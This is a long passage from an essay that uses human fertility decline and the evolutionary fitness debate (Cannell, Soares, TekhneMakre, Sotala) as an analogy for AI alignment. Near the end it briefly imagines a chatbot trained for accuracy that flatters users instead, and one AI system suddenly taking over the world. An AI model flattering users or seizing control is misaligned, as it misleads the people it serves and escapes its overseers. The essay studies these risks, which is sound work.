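A simplified example shows how small families can spread by copying even though natural selection works against them in every generation. Suppose half of all couples have two children and the other half have four. If everyone copied their parents, only a third of the next generation would have small families. Now suppose that half of each generation copies its parents and the other half copies successful people, nine in ten of whom have small families. The share with small families rises from 50% to 62%, then to 67%, and levels off at 75%.

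People also tend to do what most people around them do. This conformity holds small families back while they are rare and helps them spread once they are common, so a community can keep having large families for a long time and then change quickly. In one model that Colleran describes, small families spread even against strong natural selection if people learn a lot from their peers and don't conform too much. In another, parents pass on only a wish for education, but educated children learn more from teachers, so small-family norms spread as a by-product.

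### Fewer relatives to encourage births

*Influences on Communication about Reproduction* (Newson, Postmes and colleagues, 2006) proposes that relatives encourage births slightly more than other people do, and that norms drift towards smaller families when relatives make up less of a person's social life. In a village where most people are related, a young woman gets much of her advice from people who would gain genetically from her children, whereas in a city most of it comes from colleagues and friends who wouldn't.

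A small bias in advice can add up over generations. Suppose relatives recommend families a fifth larger than the current norm, everyone else recommends families a fifth smaller, and each generation adopts the average of what it hears. If relatives give 80% of the advice, the norm rises by 12% per generation. If they give 30%, it falls by 8%, and a norm of six children drops to about four after five generations. That would take well over a century, but rich English families changed within about forty years, so the bias would have to be much stronger to explain that change.

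Newson and colleagues tested the bias with 379 women, who each read a story in which a childless woman called Nicola asks an older woman whether to have a baby. The older woman was Nicola's mother in half of the stories and a friend in the other half. Participants wrote the older woman's reply and then gave their own opinion. When Nicola's husband was dying and she would have to raise the child alone, the odds of favouring a pregnancy were about a quarter as high among women who had played the mother as among those who had played the friend. When Nicola was well placed to raise a child, the odds were about twice as high among women who had played the mother. Both results would be expected if mothers want grandchildren who are likely to survive.

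The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The difference in the easy situations could be due to chance. Participants' written replies also didn't differ reliably between mothers and friends, and the theory depends on what people tell each other, not what they privately think. Real relatives don't always encourage births either. Colleran notes that their effect on fertility varies a great deal between societies.

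### Provinces, villages and television

The classic evidence for imitation comes from the European Fertility Project, in which Princeton demographers dated the start of the fertility decline in hundreds of provinces. They defined the start as the point when births within marriage had fallen by a tenth. England reached that point around 1892, when about 15% of its working men were in farming, and Bulgaria around 1912, when about 70% were. More than half of the provinces outside France began their decline between 1890 and 1920, although their economies had little in common. Language seemed to matter more. In Belgium, French-speaking villages limited births earlier than nearby Dutch-speaking villages.

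However, neighbouring places may also share economic conditions, and a language border can separate labour markets as well as limit conversation, because people look for work where they can speak to the employer. Provincial averages also hide differences between towns and villages. Later studies of smaller districts in Prussia found that economic change mattered more than the provincial figures had suggested.

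Researchers can separate these causes better in a small area where everyone has the same religion and much the same economy. For *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2014), Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues interviewed 1,995 women in 21 villages and one town, all within about 30 square kilometres of a farming region in Poland. Women aged 45 and over had 3.8 children on average, with community averages ranging from 3.0 to 4.8.

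Better-educated women had fewer children, as in most countries. A woman one standard deviation above her community's average education had about 13% fewer. But the education of the other women in the community mattered at least as much. Where a community's average education was one standard deviation higher, women had about 18% fewer children, whatever their own schooling. These estimates account for differences in wealth, farming, population density and involvement in the market economy. The predicted number of children fell from 3.25 in the least educated communities to 1.64 in the most educated.

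Women without a university-level education accounted for most of this pattern. Where more of their neighbours had one, they had fewer children, and their friends and contacts were better educated. This fits imitation better than it fits separate calculations by each couple. The idea that relatives lose influence doesn't fit, because women in better-educated communities had just as many relatives among their close contacts.

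But Colleran and colleagues did not assign women to villages at random. A better-educated village may also have a better school or a bus to an office job, either of which would give every woman there a reason to have fewer children. Small families may also have raised a village's average education, since parents who had fewer children early on could afford to keep their daughters in school. Such explanations are hard to rule out with only 22 communities.

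The spread of television in Brazil comes closer to an experiment. The economists Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea studied it in *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012). The Globo network, which made nearly all of Brazil's popular serials, reached different areas in different years. About 72% of the leading female characters under 50 had no children and 21% had one, at a time when real Brazilian families were large. Once an area received Globo's signal, the yearly chance that a woman there gave birth fell by about half a percentage point, or 5%. The effect was largest among poorer women. Parents often named babies after characters, which shows they were paying attention to the serials.

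The signal may have reached places that were about to change anyway, although La Ferrara and her colleagues found no sign of this in earlier births. Advertisements between episodes may also have made viewers want things that compete with children for money. Even if the serials caused the whole effect, it was small. The average number of children per woman in Brazil fell from nearly six in 1970 to about three by 1991, and a 5% reduction from six is 0.3 children, or about a tenth of that fall.

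Some evidence fits economic explanations better than imitation. In *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, Varas Enríquez, McKerracher and Montalva Rivera (2022) studied the timing of births among 6,802 Chilean women born in the 1960s. They expected high-status women to start late under both theories, but to leave long gaps between births if small families spread from people of high status, and fairly short gaps if women were protecting careers. Better-off women started later, had shorter gaps and stopped earlier. Varas Enríquez and colleagues treat the theories as complementary, and women can copy a career as well as a family size. Colleran makes a similar point about prestige, since a woman who copies a successful neighbour's small family may be following fashion or may have learned from the neighbour that having fewer children has economic benefits.

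### Is family size heritable?

As Stulp and colleagues argue, natural selection still operates in industrial societies. People differ in how many children they have, so genes that lead to larger families can become more common even if every child survives. This contradicts the naturalist David Attenborough's claim that humans stopped natural selection when they began to raise nearly all their babies.

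Selection can only change a trait to the extent that it is heritable. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences, in a particular population at a particular time. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical and fraternal twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary, so if identical twins resemble each other more, genes are probably the reason. For example, if numbers of children correlate at 0.35 between identical twins and 0.20 between fraternal twins, doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.30.

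Most estimates of the heritability of fertility in modern populations lie between 0.2 and 0.4, according to *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018). In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher found in family records that a woman had 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had had. He doubled this to get a heritability of about 0.4, because a mother supplies half of her daughter's genes. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* gives a lower estimate of about 0.15, from a study of the gaps between births.

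Among Danish twins born between 1870 and 1910, the heritability of family size rose from near zero before the fertility decline to between 0.4 and 0.5 during it. This is probably because women who wanted two children and women who wanted eight often had similar numbers until birth control became more common. In *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*, heritability also tends to be higher in decades when people had fewer children, though those estimates come from ordinary siblings and parents, who share a home as well as genes.

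Parents can also pass on family size by example. Murphy (2013), in *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, found that people from larger families tended to have more children in all 46 populations he studied, across 28 countries. The link had been growing stronger but no longer seemed to be. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related* reports that in France, after allowing for social and economic differences, the link was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for women born in the late 1920s.

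### Models that predict a rebound

In *What if fertility decline isn't permanent*, Burger and DeLong (2016) use evolutionary arguments to question demographers' usual assumption that the fall in births is permanent. They argue that birth rates depend partly on genes and also respond to social and ecological conditions, so there is little reason to expect them to stay the same.

Collins and Page, two economists, turned the genetic part into a forecast. They used the equation that animal breeders use to predict how much a trait will change in one generation:

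Δf = h²(θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, θ is the average size of the family that a child comes from, and h² is the heritability. θ is larger than f because large families contribute more children to the average. Suppose four women have 0, 1, 2 and 5 children, so f is 2. Of their eight children, one comes from a family of one, two from a family of two and five from a family of five, so θ is 3.75. With a heritability of 0.3, women in the next generation would have on average 0.3 × (3.75 − 2), or about half a child, more than their mothers' generation.

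For whole countries, Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for counts. In that distribution θ is always one more than f, so a heritability of 0.3 raises fertility by 0.3 children per generation, whatever the starting point. They took a generation as 30 years and put this rise into the United Nations' population model. Europe's total fertility rate then reached 2.46 by the end of the century instead of 1.83, and the world's population reached 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion.

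The same rule gives a rough idea of how long selection would take to return a country to 2.1 children per woman if nothing else changed.

| Country and current fertility rate | Heritability 0.15 | Heritability 0.3 | Heritability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1.6 | 100 years | 50 years | about 40 years |
| Japan, 1.14 | about 190 years | about 95 years | about 70 years |
| South Korea, 0.9 | 240 years | 120 years | 90 years |

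If most couples have the same number of children, θ is closer to f and the rise is slower. The delay matters because the size at which the world's population finally settles depends heavily on when a rebound begins, as the scenarios in *Long-term population projections* show.

These forecasts have done badly so far. In *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, Collins and Richards (2012) proposed that a rise in births then under way in rich countries was the start of a broad return to above-replacement fertility, but births in most of those countries have since fallen. IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, reports in *Is low fertility really an economic threat* that even the Nordic countries have had unexpectedly steep declines. Collins and Page projected that the global fertility rate would fall to 2.21 by 2095–2100, but it is already about that low.

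A failed forecast doesn't show that selection has stopped, because something else may have pushed births down faster than selection pushed them up. For example, genetic data from Britain and the Netherlands in *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* suggest that selection now favours women who have their first child earlier. Yet women's average age at first birth rose by four or five years over about fifty years.

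The Uppsala families that Goodman and colleagues traced are a more direct problem for the model. People from families of seven or more had no more children than people from families of one or two, so in that generation there was almost no inherited difference in fertility for selection to act on. Heritability may have been higher in other places and later generations, but holding it at 0.3 for eighty years in a forecast is a strong assumption.

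### New reasons to have few children

*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) presents a model that explains how low fertility could last. The model distinguishes between the ways of life people would prefer and those they have seen. In a village where everyone has a large family, people who would be happier with a small one may still have a large one because they know no alternative. When a low-fertility lifestyle appears, these people adopt it and births fall quickly. Colleran reports that the model starts with 80% of people having this hidden preference for a small family.

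If only one low-fertility lifestyle ever appears, births recover. People who don't want it keep having large families, their children tend to share their preferences, and after enough generations people with those preferences are the majority. But someone who resists one such lifestyle may adopt the next. A woman with no interest in an office career might still like to travel through her thirties or spend everything on one child's schooling. If new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing quickly, fertility can stay low indefinitely, because each one appeals to some people the earlier ones didn't.

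Collins and Page accept that this could happen and mention absorbing virtual reality as a possible future example. But they argue that a new lifestyle would have to differ in kind from the old ones, because the growing part of the population would be people who had kept having children despite careers, contraception and high incomes. Many truly different ways of discouraging births have appeared in the past two centuries. Their model doesn't estimate how many remain, and nobody knows.

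*Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* argues that fertility can also stay low without new lifestyles if too few children have large families as their parents did. Suppose women in one group average three children, but only 60% of those children have large families themselves. Each woman then has, on average, 1.8 children who do so, fewer than the two needed to replace her and her partner. The group shrinks unless outsiders join it, even though its fertility is above replacement and partly heritable.

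### The Amish and other religious groups

High-fertility religious groups in rich countries are a good test of whether small families spread by imitation, because they live next to people who have them and could copy them. Some writers expect such groups to replace everyone else eventually, an argument that the forum post *Demography and destiny* discusses.

The Amish, a Protestant group in North America who limit their use of modern technology, come closest to that prediction. Researchers at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimate that there were about 178,000 Amish in 2000 and 400,000 in 2024, so the group doubles about every twenty years. Amish women have around six children on average, and about 85% of the children join the church as adults. Each couple therefore has about five children who become Amish adults, so the group grows about two and a half times per generation. At the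 present rate, it would take about two centuries to match today's population of the United States.

The Amish also keep out most of the influences through which small families are supposed to spread. Their children usually leave school at about 14, typically after being taught by an Amish teacher, and their homes have no television. The community respects people who live by its rules, and most of those people have large families. Colleran describes such groups as blocking change in family size while adopting some useful technology from outside. The Amish refuse to copy their neighbours and keep large families in one of the richest countries in the world, so their growth is good evidence that imitation is important.

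Other religious groups have held on to their beliefs better than their high birth rates. Hutterite women, who live in farming colonies on the North American plains, had about ten children on average around 1950 and now have roughly half as many. Ultra-Orthodox women in Israel averaged about 7.5 in the early 2000s and about 6.4 two decades later. The change was fastest in Catholic Quebec, where women had about four children on average in the late 1950s and fewer than two by the early 1970s, as the Church lost control of schools and hospitals.

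Defection matters more as birth rates fall. A group whose women have six children each can lose two-thirds of those children and still replace itself, but one whose women have 2.5 can lose only a fifth. If Amish women had 2.5 children each and the Amish still kept 85% of them, the group would grow by only about 6% per generation. Whether strict groups replace everyone else therefore depends less on their birth rates today than on whether they can stay separate for another two centuries. By then they would be far too numerous to live mostly on farms and in small workshops.

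### A slower process and a faster one

In the usual comparison with AI training, one process builds the drives and a new environment makes them misfire. In humans, culture also acts on the drives, and can change what counts as success or a good childhood within a decade or two. Copying successful people is itself a drive, which natural selection favoured because it used to help people leave descendants. When the most admired people have one child or none, the same drive leads to fewer births, even though the desire for respect hasn't changed.

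Natural selection also continues, whereas engineers normally stop training an AI model's weights before they release it. Selection may therefore still reverse low fertility, though this could take a century or more and culture may keep undoing it. Selection would favour whatever goes with large families under present conditions, such as a strong longing for babies, a dislike of contraception or loyalty to a strict church. None of these requires a person to care about genetic fitness, so even if births recovered completely, people would still be acting on drives.

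## By which measure of fitness do humans succeed or fail?

Whether humans do well or badly at what natural selection favours depends on the measure of fitness. About eight billion people are alive, more than ever before, and the Amish are growing fast in number, but South Korean women have too few children to replace their own generation. Some writers on AI think humans are a spectacular success, and much of their disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about which measure to use.

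### What biologists count

The simplest measure is absolute fitness, which for humans is half the number of a person's children who reach adulthood. Biologists halve the number in species with two sexes because each child has two parents, as *Substitution load revisited* notes in its glossary. A woman with two surviving children has an absolute fitness of one, so she has exactly replaced herself.

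Inclusive fitness adds a person's effects on relatives, but it excludes whatever part of the person's own offspring was due to other people's help or harm. *The inclusive fitness controversy* quotes this definition from William Hamilton, the biologist who introduced the idea in 1964. Suppose a woman has three children, one of whom survived only because her mother helped, and she enables her sister to raise one extra child. Her inclusive fitness is 3 − 1 + ½ × 1, or 2.5. The child her mother saved counts towards the mother's inclusive fitness instead.

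Inclusive fitness counts only the effects an individual has, so an uncle's ten nieces and nephews add nothing to his inclusive fitness unless he helped bring some of them into existence or keep them alive. *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness* corrects biologists who had reasoned from an animal's total number of siblings instead of from how its behaviour changed that number. For the same reason, nobody's inclusive fitness rises just because the human population grows.

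A gene variant's share of the gene pool is the proportion of all copies of that gene, in some population, that are of that variant. If p is the share now, w is the average number of offspring that carriers leave, and w̄ is the average for the whole population, then the share in the next generation is

p′ = p × w / w̄

*Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* gives this as the standard formula for the simple case of asexual reproduction. Suppose carriers of a variant grow from 100 to 200 while everyone else grows from 900 to 2,800. Then w is 2 and w̄ is 3, so the carriers' share falls from 10% to 6.7% even though their number has doubled. The opposite can happen in a shrinking population. If carriers fall from 100 to 90 while everyone else falls from 900 to 410, the carriers' share rises from 10% to 18%.

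Long-run descendants are harder to count, because some children have better prospects of having families than others. Biologists therefore use reproductive value, the genetic contribution to the distant future expected from an individual of a given age, sex and condition. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* adds up the parent's share of its offspring's reproductive value and compares the total with the one expected for the parent's own class. Even a healthy child adds little to this measure if they will probably never have a family. The relatedness-weighted score that Goodman and colleagues calculated in Uppsala is a version of it.

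The coarsest measure of fitness is persistence, or whether a species still exists. In the 1950s, the geneticist J. M. Thoday proposed a similar measure, the probability that a group will still have descendants after a very long time.

### Success by number

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), the AI researcher Jacob Cannell measures success by the number of copies of human genes. ("Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, and the "sharp left turn" is Soares's phrase for a moment when an AI's abilities outrun its good behaviour.) Cannell scores humans more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. The figure looks about right, since there are eight billion people and probably fewer than half a million chimpanzees.

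Human brains made this growth possible, so Cannell considers the evolution of this powerful new kind of mind a great success for natural selection. If intelligent species often stopped acting in ways that spread their genes, he would expect us to find the ruins of some that stopped breeding and died out, but we haven't found any. He concedes that we couldn't be here to look if our own ancestors had died out that way. A commenter on the post adds that we would also find no ruins if intelligence hardly ever evolves.

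Low birth rates would take a long time to undo the human lead. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before. A population would take about 27 generations, or more than 750 years, to shrink ten-thousandfold, and selection for larger families might reverse the decline long before then.

But the human population has grown since 1800 mainly because fewer children die, while births per woman have fallen. People wanted medicine and reliable food for themselves and their families; they weren't trying to spread their genes. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a published dialogue with Cannell, the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre argues that technology brings power, which is useful for almost any aim. The population growth that came with technology is therefore weak evidence of what people want. What they do once they have power to spare is better evidence,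 and that includes the low birth rates of rich countries.

Cannell objects that TekhneMakre is relying on predictions of a future decline, and that only the past counts as evidence. He is right that nobody knows whether the human population will collapse. But the low birth rates and the decisions behind them have already happened.

Another commenter prefers to measure total body mass, and by that measure only cattle do better than humans. Cattle are numerous because people breed them for food, so a species can become very common for reasons that have little to do with its own drives.

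### A gene that spreads while its species shrinks

Cannell's critics say that selection acts on a gene's share of the population, not its total number of copies. TekhneMakre illustrates this with two imaginary genes. Carriers of gene A have slightly more offspring than their neighbours, but every copy of A slightly reduces the number of offspring that everyone has. Gene B has the opposite effects, so its carriers have slightly fewer offspring than their neighbours, but each copy slightly raises the number that everyone has.

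Suppose each individual inherits either gene A or gene B from a single parent, and carriers of A always have 10% more surviving offspring than carriers of B. Carriers of B average 1.05 surviving offspring when A is rare and 0.85 when nearly everyone has A. A then goes from 1% of the population to 99% in about 96 generations. The population starts shrinking when about half its members carry A, and ends up losing 6.5% per generation. Selection still favors A, because its carriers always outreproduce carriers of B. B disappears, even though a population made up entirely of B carriers would grow by about 5% per generation.

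Natural selection can also spread traits that leave organisms with fewer offspring. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water, so trunks spread. Once every plant has one, they all shade each other, use energy to grow wood and bear less fruit. Genes can spread in a similar way. In maize, only one of the four sets of chromosomes that form during egg production ends up in the egg. *Genes did misalignment first* describes maize chromosomes with "knobs" that attract the fibres which pull chromosomes apart, so they get into the egg more often than chance would predict. Genes that raise their own odds of being inherited can spread even if they kill some of the organism's healthy reproductive cells and reduce its number of offspring.

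Cannell replies that such genes fail in the long run if they are too successful, and that organisms have evolved defences against them. The defences exist, but they can evolve without selection for the good of the species, because a gene that suppresses a cheating gene elsewhere in the genome becomes more common by doing so.

The dispute is narrower than it sounds, because within one population the variant that multiplies fastest also gains share. Counting copies and measuring share therefore identify the same variant as the fittest, but only the number of copies shows whether the population grew. A commenter on *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* makes the related point that relative fitness is just absolute fitness rescaled when a population's size is constant. When the size changes, biologists need more complicated models.

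### Success by lasting

Katja Grace, another AI researcher, argues that humans succeed if fitness means persistence. She uses "natural selection" broadly, to mean that whatever tends to exist is favoured, including ideas, tools and rocks at the bottom of mountains. People don't have fifty children each, but she thinks humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies. Very few things could do that, so she thinks humans are doing astonishingly well by this standard, though she also sees a large chance that we will destroy ourselves.

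The usual reply is that this is group selection under another name, the idea Lack rejected that traits evolve because they benefit the group. Critics point to the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes the average of a trait. If offspring exactly resemble their parents, it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is an individual's number of offspring, and the covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. In the first numerical example, z is 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else. The covariance is −0.1 and w̄ is 3, so the carriers' share changes by −0.033, from 10% to 6.7%. If everyone had three times as many offspring, the covariance and w̄ would both triple and the share would change by the same amount. The formula has no term for how large a population is or how long it lasts.

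Species die out at different rates, and this partly determines which ones we see today, but it has had little opportunity to shape human desires. Our ancestors have lived through more than 200,000 generations since they split from the ancestors of chimpanzees, and selection acted on thousands of individuals in each one, but palaeontologists know of only about twenty species on our side of the split. Surviving and expanding also help with almost any goal, so even a humanity that colonised the galaxy might be pursuing something quite different from what selection favoured.

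### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI, thinks the usual argument treats fitness as a goal when it only measures how strongly selection favours a trait. Pale peppered moths were common in England until soot darkened the trees. Dark moths then became common because birds found them harder to see, and the pale ones recovered after the air became cleaner. Selection favoured pale wings, then dark ones, then pale ones again, although one can describe all of this as selection for fitness.

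In his clearest example, a breeder who likes pale moths starts with 100 moths, of which 36 have two copies of a pale variant, 48 have one and 16 have none. He breeds all of the first group, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies, the pale variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark one from 80 to 2,600. The pale variant's fitness is therefore 45 and the dark one's 32.5. These values measure how strongly the breeder preferred pale moths, but he was trying to breed pale moths rather than fit ones.

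Biologists have made a similar point. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) argues that each of four definitions of fitness can measure the intensity of selection. It adds that one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

The comparison with AI survives this objection. A breeder's preference determines the fitness figures, but nobody in a sooty wood prefers dark moths, which become common only because more of them survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction therefore explain why selection favoured each colour and why it changed direction. TekhneMakre drops the idea that evolution has goals of its own and argues instead that a process selects strongly for one thing and produces a mind that makes plans and pursues something else. That description fits humans whether or not anyone calls fitness a target.

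Sotala also argues that limiting births is nothing new. Foragers who often move camp have long kept their families small, sometimes by killing newborns. In one set of 141 births that anthropologists recorded among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 ended in infanticide. He thinks people evolved to weigh children against other wants and still do.

This may well be right about the drives. But for a nomadic mother who could carry only one small child, a second baby might have endangered both children, so giving it up could leave her with more surviving children. In twentieth-century Uppsala, by contrast, people with smaller families had fewer descendants. If the same drives no longer lead to the same result, that is misgeneralization. Sotala accepts that behaviour can persist after its consequences have changed, but he denies that the human case shows a trained system would drift so far from its training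 that nobody would recognise it.

### What the birth rates show on each measure

| Measure | What the evidence shows | Whose result it is |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime offspring | Most people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could | The individual's |
| Inclusive fitness | Almost certainly far below what people could achieve | The individual's |
| Share of the gene pool | Falls for those with smaller families than the people around them | A gene variant's, within a chosen population |
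| Number of copies | Extremely high, but likely to fall if births stay below replacement | The population's or species' |
| Long-run descendants | Fewer for small families, at least in Sweden | The family line's |
| Persistence | No failure so far | The species' |

Helping relatives can't make up for many missing children. A childless woman would have to enable her siblings to have four extra children to match the two she could have had herself, and in rich countries few families have four children in total.

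A person's share of the gene pool depends on which population is counted. Ignoring child deaths, a South Korean woman with two children has 2.5 times the national average of 0.8, so her share of the Korean gene pool grows. In Niger, where women in their forties had 7.6 children on average, she would have about a quarter of the average. If everyone had exactly two children, nobody's share would change, however small the population became. A low birth rate is therefore not in itself a failure by this measure.

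People fail in that they could easily gain a much larger share of the next generation and don't. One extra child equals 125% of the average woman's family size in Korea, compared with 13% in Niger. The fewer children other people have, the more each extra child adds to a parent's share, so a fitness maximizer would try hardest to have a large family in a low-fertility country.

Cannell thinks individual failures don't matter, because in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce, and selection works only if some fail. TekhneMakre answers that the reason for the failure matters. A stag that loses every fight for mates has failed despite trying, while a couple who use contraception could have had more children and chose not to. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asks readers to imagine an offer to kill them and use their atoms to build a machine that spreads their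 genes as effectively as possible. Most people would be horrified. Their horror might come from the thought of dying, but Soares says he would gladly accept a replacement that pursued his own considered values.

### Choosing a measure without assuming the answer

Either side can get the result it wants by choosing the measure. Cannell writes that humans succeed by any reasonable measure and that anyone who finds a measure on which they fail is deluded, so no evidence could count against him. In a comment on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* he also calls the fitness of the species' shared genes the single most correct measure. TekhneMakre objects that no search can ever go wrong if you take the most extreme result of a long search and say it was the goal all along.

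If critics count only people who consciously use Hamilton's concept as pursuing fitness, then everyone who lived before 1964 failed by definition. Cannell reasonably objects that an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was pursuing something very close to fitness in Hamilton's sense. The evidence from birth rates doesn't depend on that definition, because it concerns how many children people have when they could have more.

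It is fairer to choose the measure using other species, before looking at human birth rates. One of Cannell's critics says he would change his mind if someone showed that gene B spreads, but on ordinary assumptions it doesn't. Microbiologists already choose their measure to fit the question. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* treats absolute fitness as the measure that matters for whether a population will die out, and relative fitness as the one that matters for whether a new mutation will take over. Human drives come from variants that took over, so the relevant measure is share of the gene pool, with inclusive fitness as its counterpart for an individual's behaviour. By that measure, individuals fall far short of what they could achieve.

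Another commenter lists objectives that fit the evolutionary record equally well, such as copies of genes in physical DNA, in DNA or accurate simulations, or in any format that works like DNA. If people ever moved their minds onto computers, they could succeed by some of these measures and fail by others. But by all of them, a couple who stop at two children leave fewer copies than they could have.

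People who agree on a measure can also disagree about what counts as success. One of Cannell's critics guessed that humans would end up with about 1% of the gene copies they could have had. Cannell replied that nobody says the richest people alive have failed at getting rich because they own $100 billion when they could have owned $100 trillion. He counts anything well above extinction as a success, while his critics judge humans against what they could have achieved.

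### Which measure matches a training objective?

In gradient descent, the counterpart of a gene's fitness is how much a network feature lowered the loss during training. The comparison has some mathematical basis, since *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes natural selection and learning algorithms with one law.

Of the six measures, share of the gene pool is the closest match to an AI system's training objective, because it describes which variants selection kept at each step. The number of copies is more like how widely people use a finished system. If a company trained a chatbot to give accurate answers and it flattered users instead, the chatbot could be a commercial success with a billion users and still have missed its training objective.

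A network's loss is an imperfect match for a gene's share. A gene can gain share by harming its rivals, but a network's loss on a set of examples usually doesn't depend on how other networks do. Programs that learn a game by playing each other are an exception, because a tactic that beats weak opponents stops working when the opponents improve.

Cannell prefers to compare natural selection with the whole AI industry, in which engineers copy and recombine ideas that work, and humanity with a large population of AI systems. These systems could serve their makers well on average even if most of them were somewhat off target, because they would err in different directions. He accepts that this comparison fails if one system suddenly takes over the world. In that case, the behaviour of very powerful individuals, such as Moulay Ismail or a modern billionaire, is a better guide than the size of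 the human population.

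## Is low fertility a harmless or a dangerous kind of failure?

People in rich countries contribute much less to the gene pool than they could, and few of them mind. Some writers on AI find this reassuring and others find it alarming, partly because their debate mixes two faults that can occur separately. An agent can fail to pursue the outer objective, and it can push one of its own drives so far that everything else suffers.

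### Four combinations

| | Keeps its drives within bounds | Pushes a drive to an extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the outer objective | A father who wants to spread his genes, has six children and stops for the sake of his marriage | A man who lives on a few dollars a day and spends the rest of his income on surrogates |
| Doesn't pursue it | A couple who stop at two and spend their money on the children, holidays and music | Someone who takes fentanyl until it kills them |

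The man with the surrogates comes from a comment on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, an essay that treats humans as a fairly encouraging example for AI. The commenter argues that men would live like this if they cared about fitness, and they don't. Pasha Kamyshev, who commented on Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, is closer to the father in the table. He cares that his children have genomes, and he would consider giving up his enjoyment of everything he sees for ten more children with his wife and enough money to give them a good start. But he thinks most people slow down once they have enough children.

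Nearly everyone else belongs in the bottom row. A person can be moderate about one thing and extreme about another. Low birth rates show that people don't pursue fitness, but to find out whether they push their drives to extremes, we also have to look at what they do with drugs, money and power.

People who pursued the outer objective could still harm each other. In another comment on Soares's essay, Ben Pace imagines women who want as many genetic children as possible, so they store their eggs and find other women to carry the pregnancies. He suspects that many women could have 50 to 100 children this way and a few could have tens of thousands. Rich women would pay for the pregnancies, and poor women would be pregnant for more than half their lives.

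### The case that the failure is harmless

People still want children and love them, and some go through IVF to have them. Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that evolution suggests generalization is robust rather than fragile. But the wish for children is itself a learned drive, and it keeps births well above zero without keeping them at replacement level.

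A second premise is that people have several satiable drives, which check one another. Someone who has eaten enough would rather see friends than eat more. The drives check one another only if every strong one is satiable. Suppose a person cares about family, comfort and land. The tenth unit of money spent on either family or comfort is worth 1, and the hundredth is worth 0.1. Each unit spent on land is worth 1, however much the person already owns.

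| Money available | Spent on family | Spent on comfort | Spent on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 980 |

If this person has 20 units to spend, they spend them exactly as someone who doesn't care about land would. If they have 1,000, they spend 98% of the budget on land. Moderate behaviour in people with moderate means therefore can't rule out a drive that would dominate their behaviour if they became powerful. The desire for children seems to be satiable in rich countries, but the desire for rank may not be, because a person's rivals keep gaining rank too.

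The last premise, that nobody fills the world with copies of one genome, is true. Even a sperm donor with a thousand children has fathered only one in every eight million people. But the relevant evidence covers only the few decades since artificial insemination became available.

### What the restraint costs

Even mildly low fertility has a compounding effect if it lasts. With replacement at 2.1 children per woman, a fertility rate of 1.4 makes each generation two-thirds the size of the one before, and a rate of 0.8 makes it 38%. The table starts from 100 births and assumes a constant fertility rate, no migration and 28 years between generations.

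| Fertility rate | Births after one generation | After two | After three | Time for eight billion people to shrink to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 90 | 82 | 74 | about 4,400 years |
| 1.4 | 67 | 44 | 30 | about 1,100 years |
| 0.8 | 38 | 15 | 6 | about 460 years |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about a century |

South Korea had 254,300 births in 2025. If its rate stayed at 0.8 for three generations, it would have about 14,000 a year.

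The commenter who described the man with the surrogates argues that, in evolutionary terms, a fertility rate just under two and a rate of zero differ only in how long extinction takes. That is correct if the rate never changes. But 4,400 years is plenty of time for large families to become common again, whereas a generation with no children leaves nobody for selection to act on.

Whether low fertility counts as harm depends on who is judging. A couple who had the two children they wanted have lost nothing, but a South Korean who wanted two and has none has lost a great deal. Old people may also have too few workers to look after them. These are losses to people, and they matter regardless of any effect on evolutionary fitness.

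Selection has no goals, so to ask what low fertility has lost, imagine an owner who started selection to get as many copies of certain genes as possible. The same commenter notes that the largest selective sweeps known in human evolution, which spread the ability to digest milk in adulthood, came from an advantage of about 5%, and puts the gain men forgo by not donating sperm at over 10,000%. Limits on donors make that figure too high for British clinics alone, but a British father of two could still have eight times as many children by donating. That is a gain of 700%, or 140 times the milk advantage, and hardly any men take it. The owner would have lost most of what he wanted, though the men themselves are content. Cannell's reply, following *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, would be that the owner still has eight billion people.

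Restraint also doesn't protect those whom a drive leaves out. Another commenter on the essay about human alignment points out that people are fairly kind to one another but much less kind to weaker animals, citing how few people are vegan. Hardly anyone has an extreme desire to eat chicken, but billions of people like it mildly and don't care much about chickens, so people kill tens of billions of them a year.

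### Soares's conditional claim

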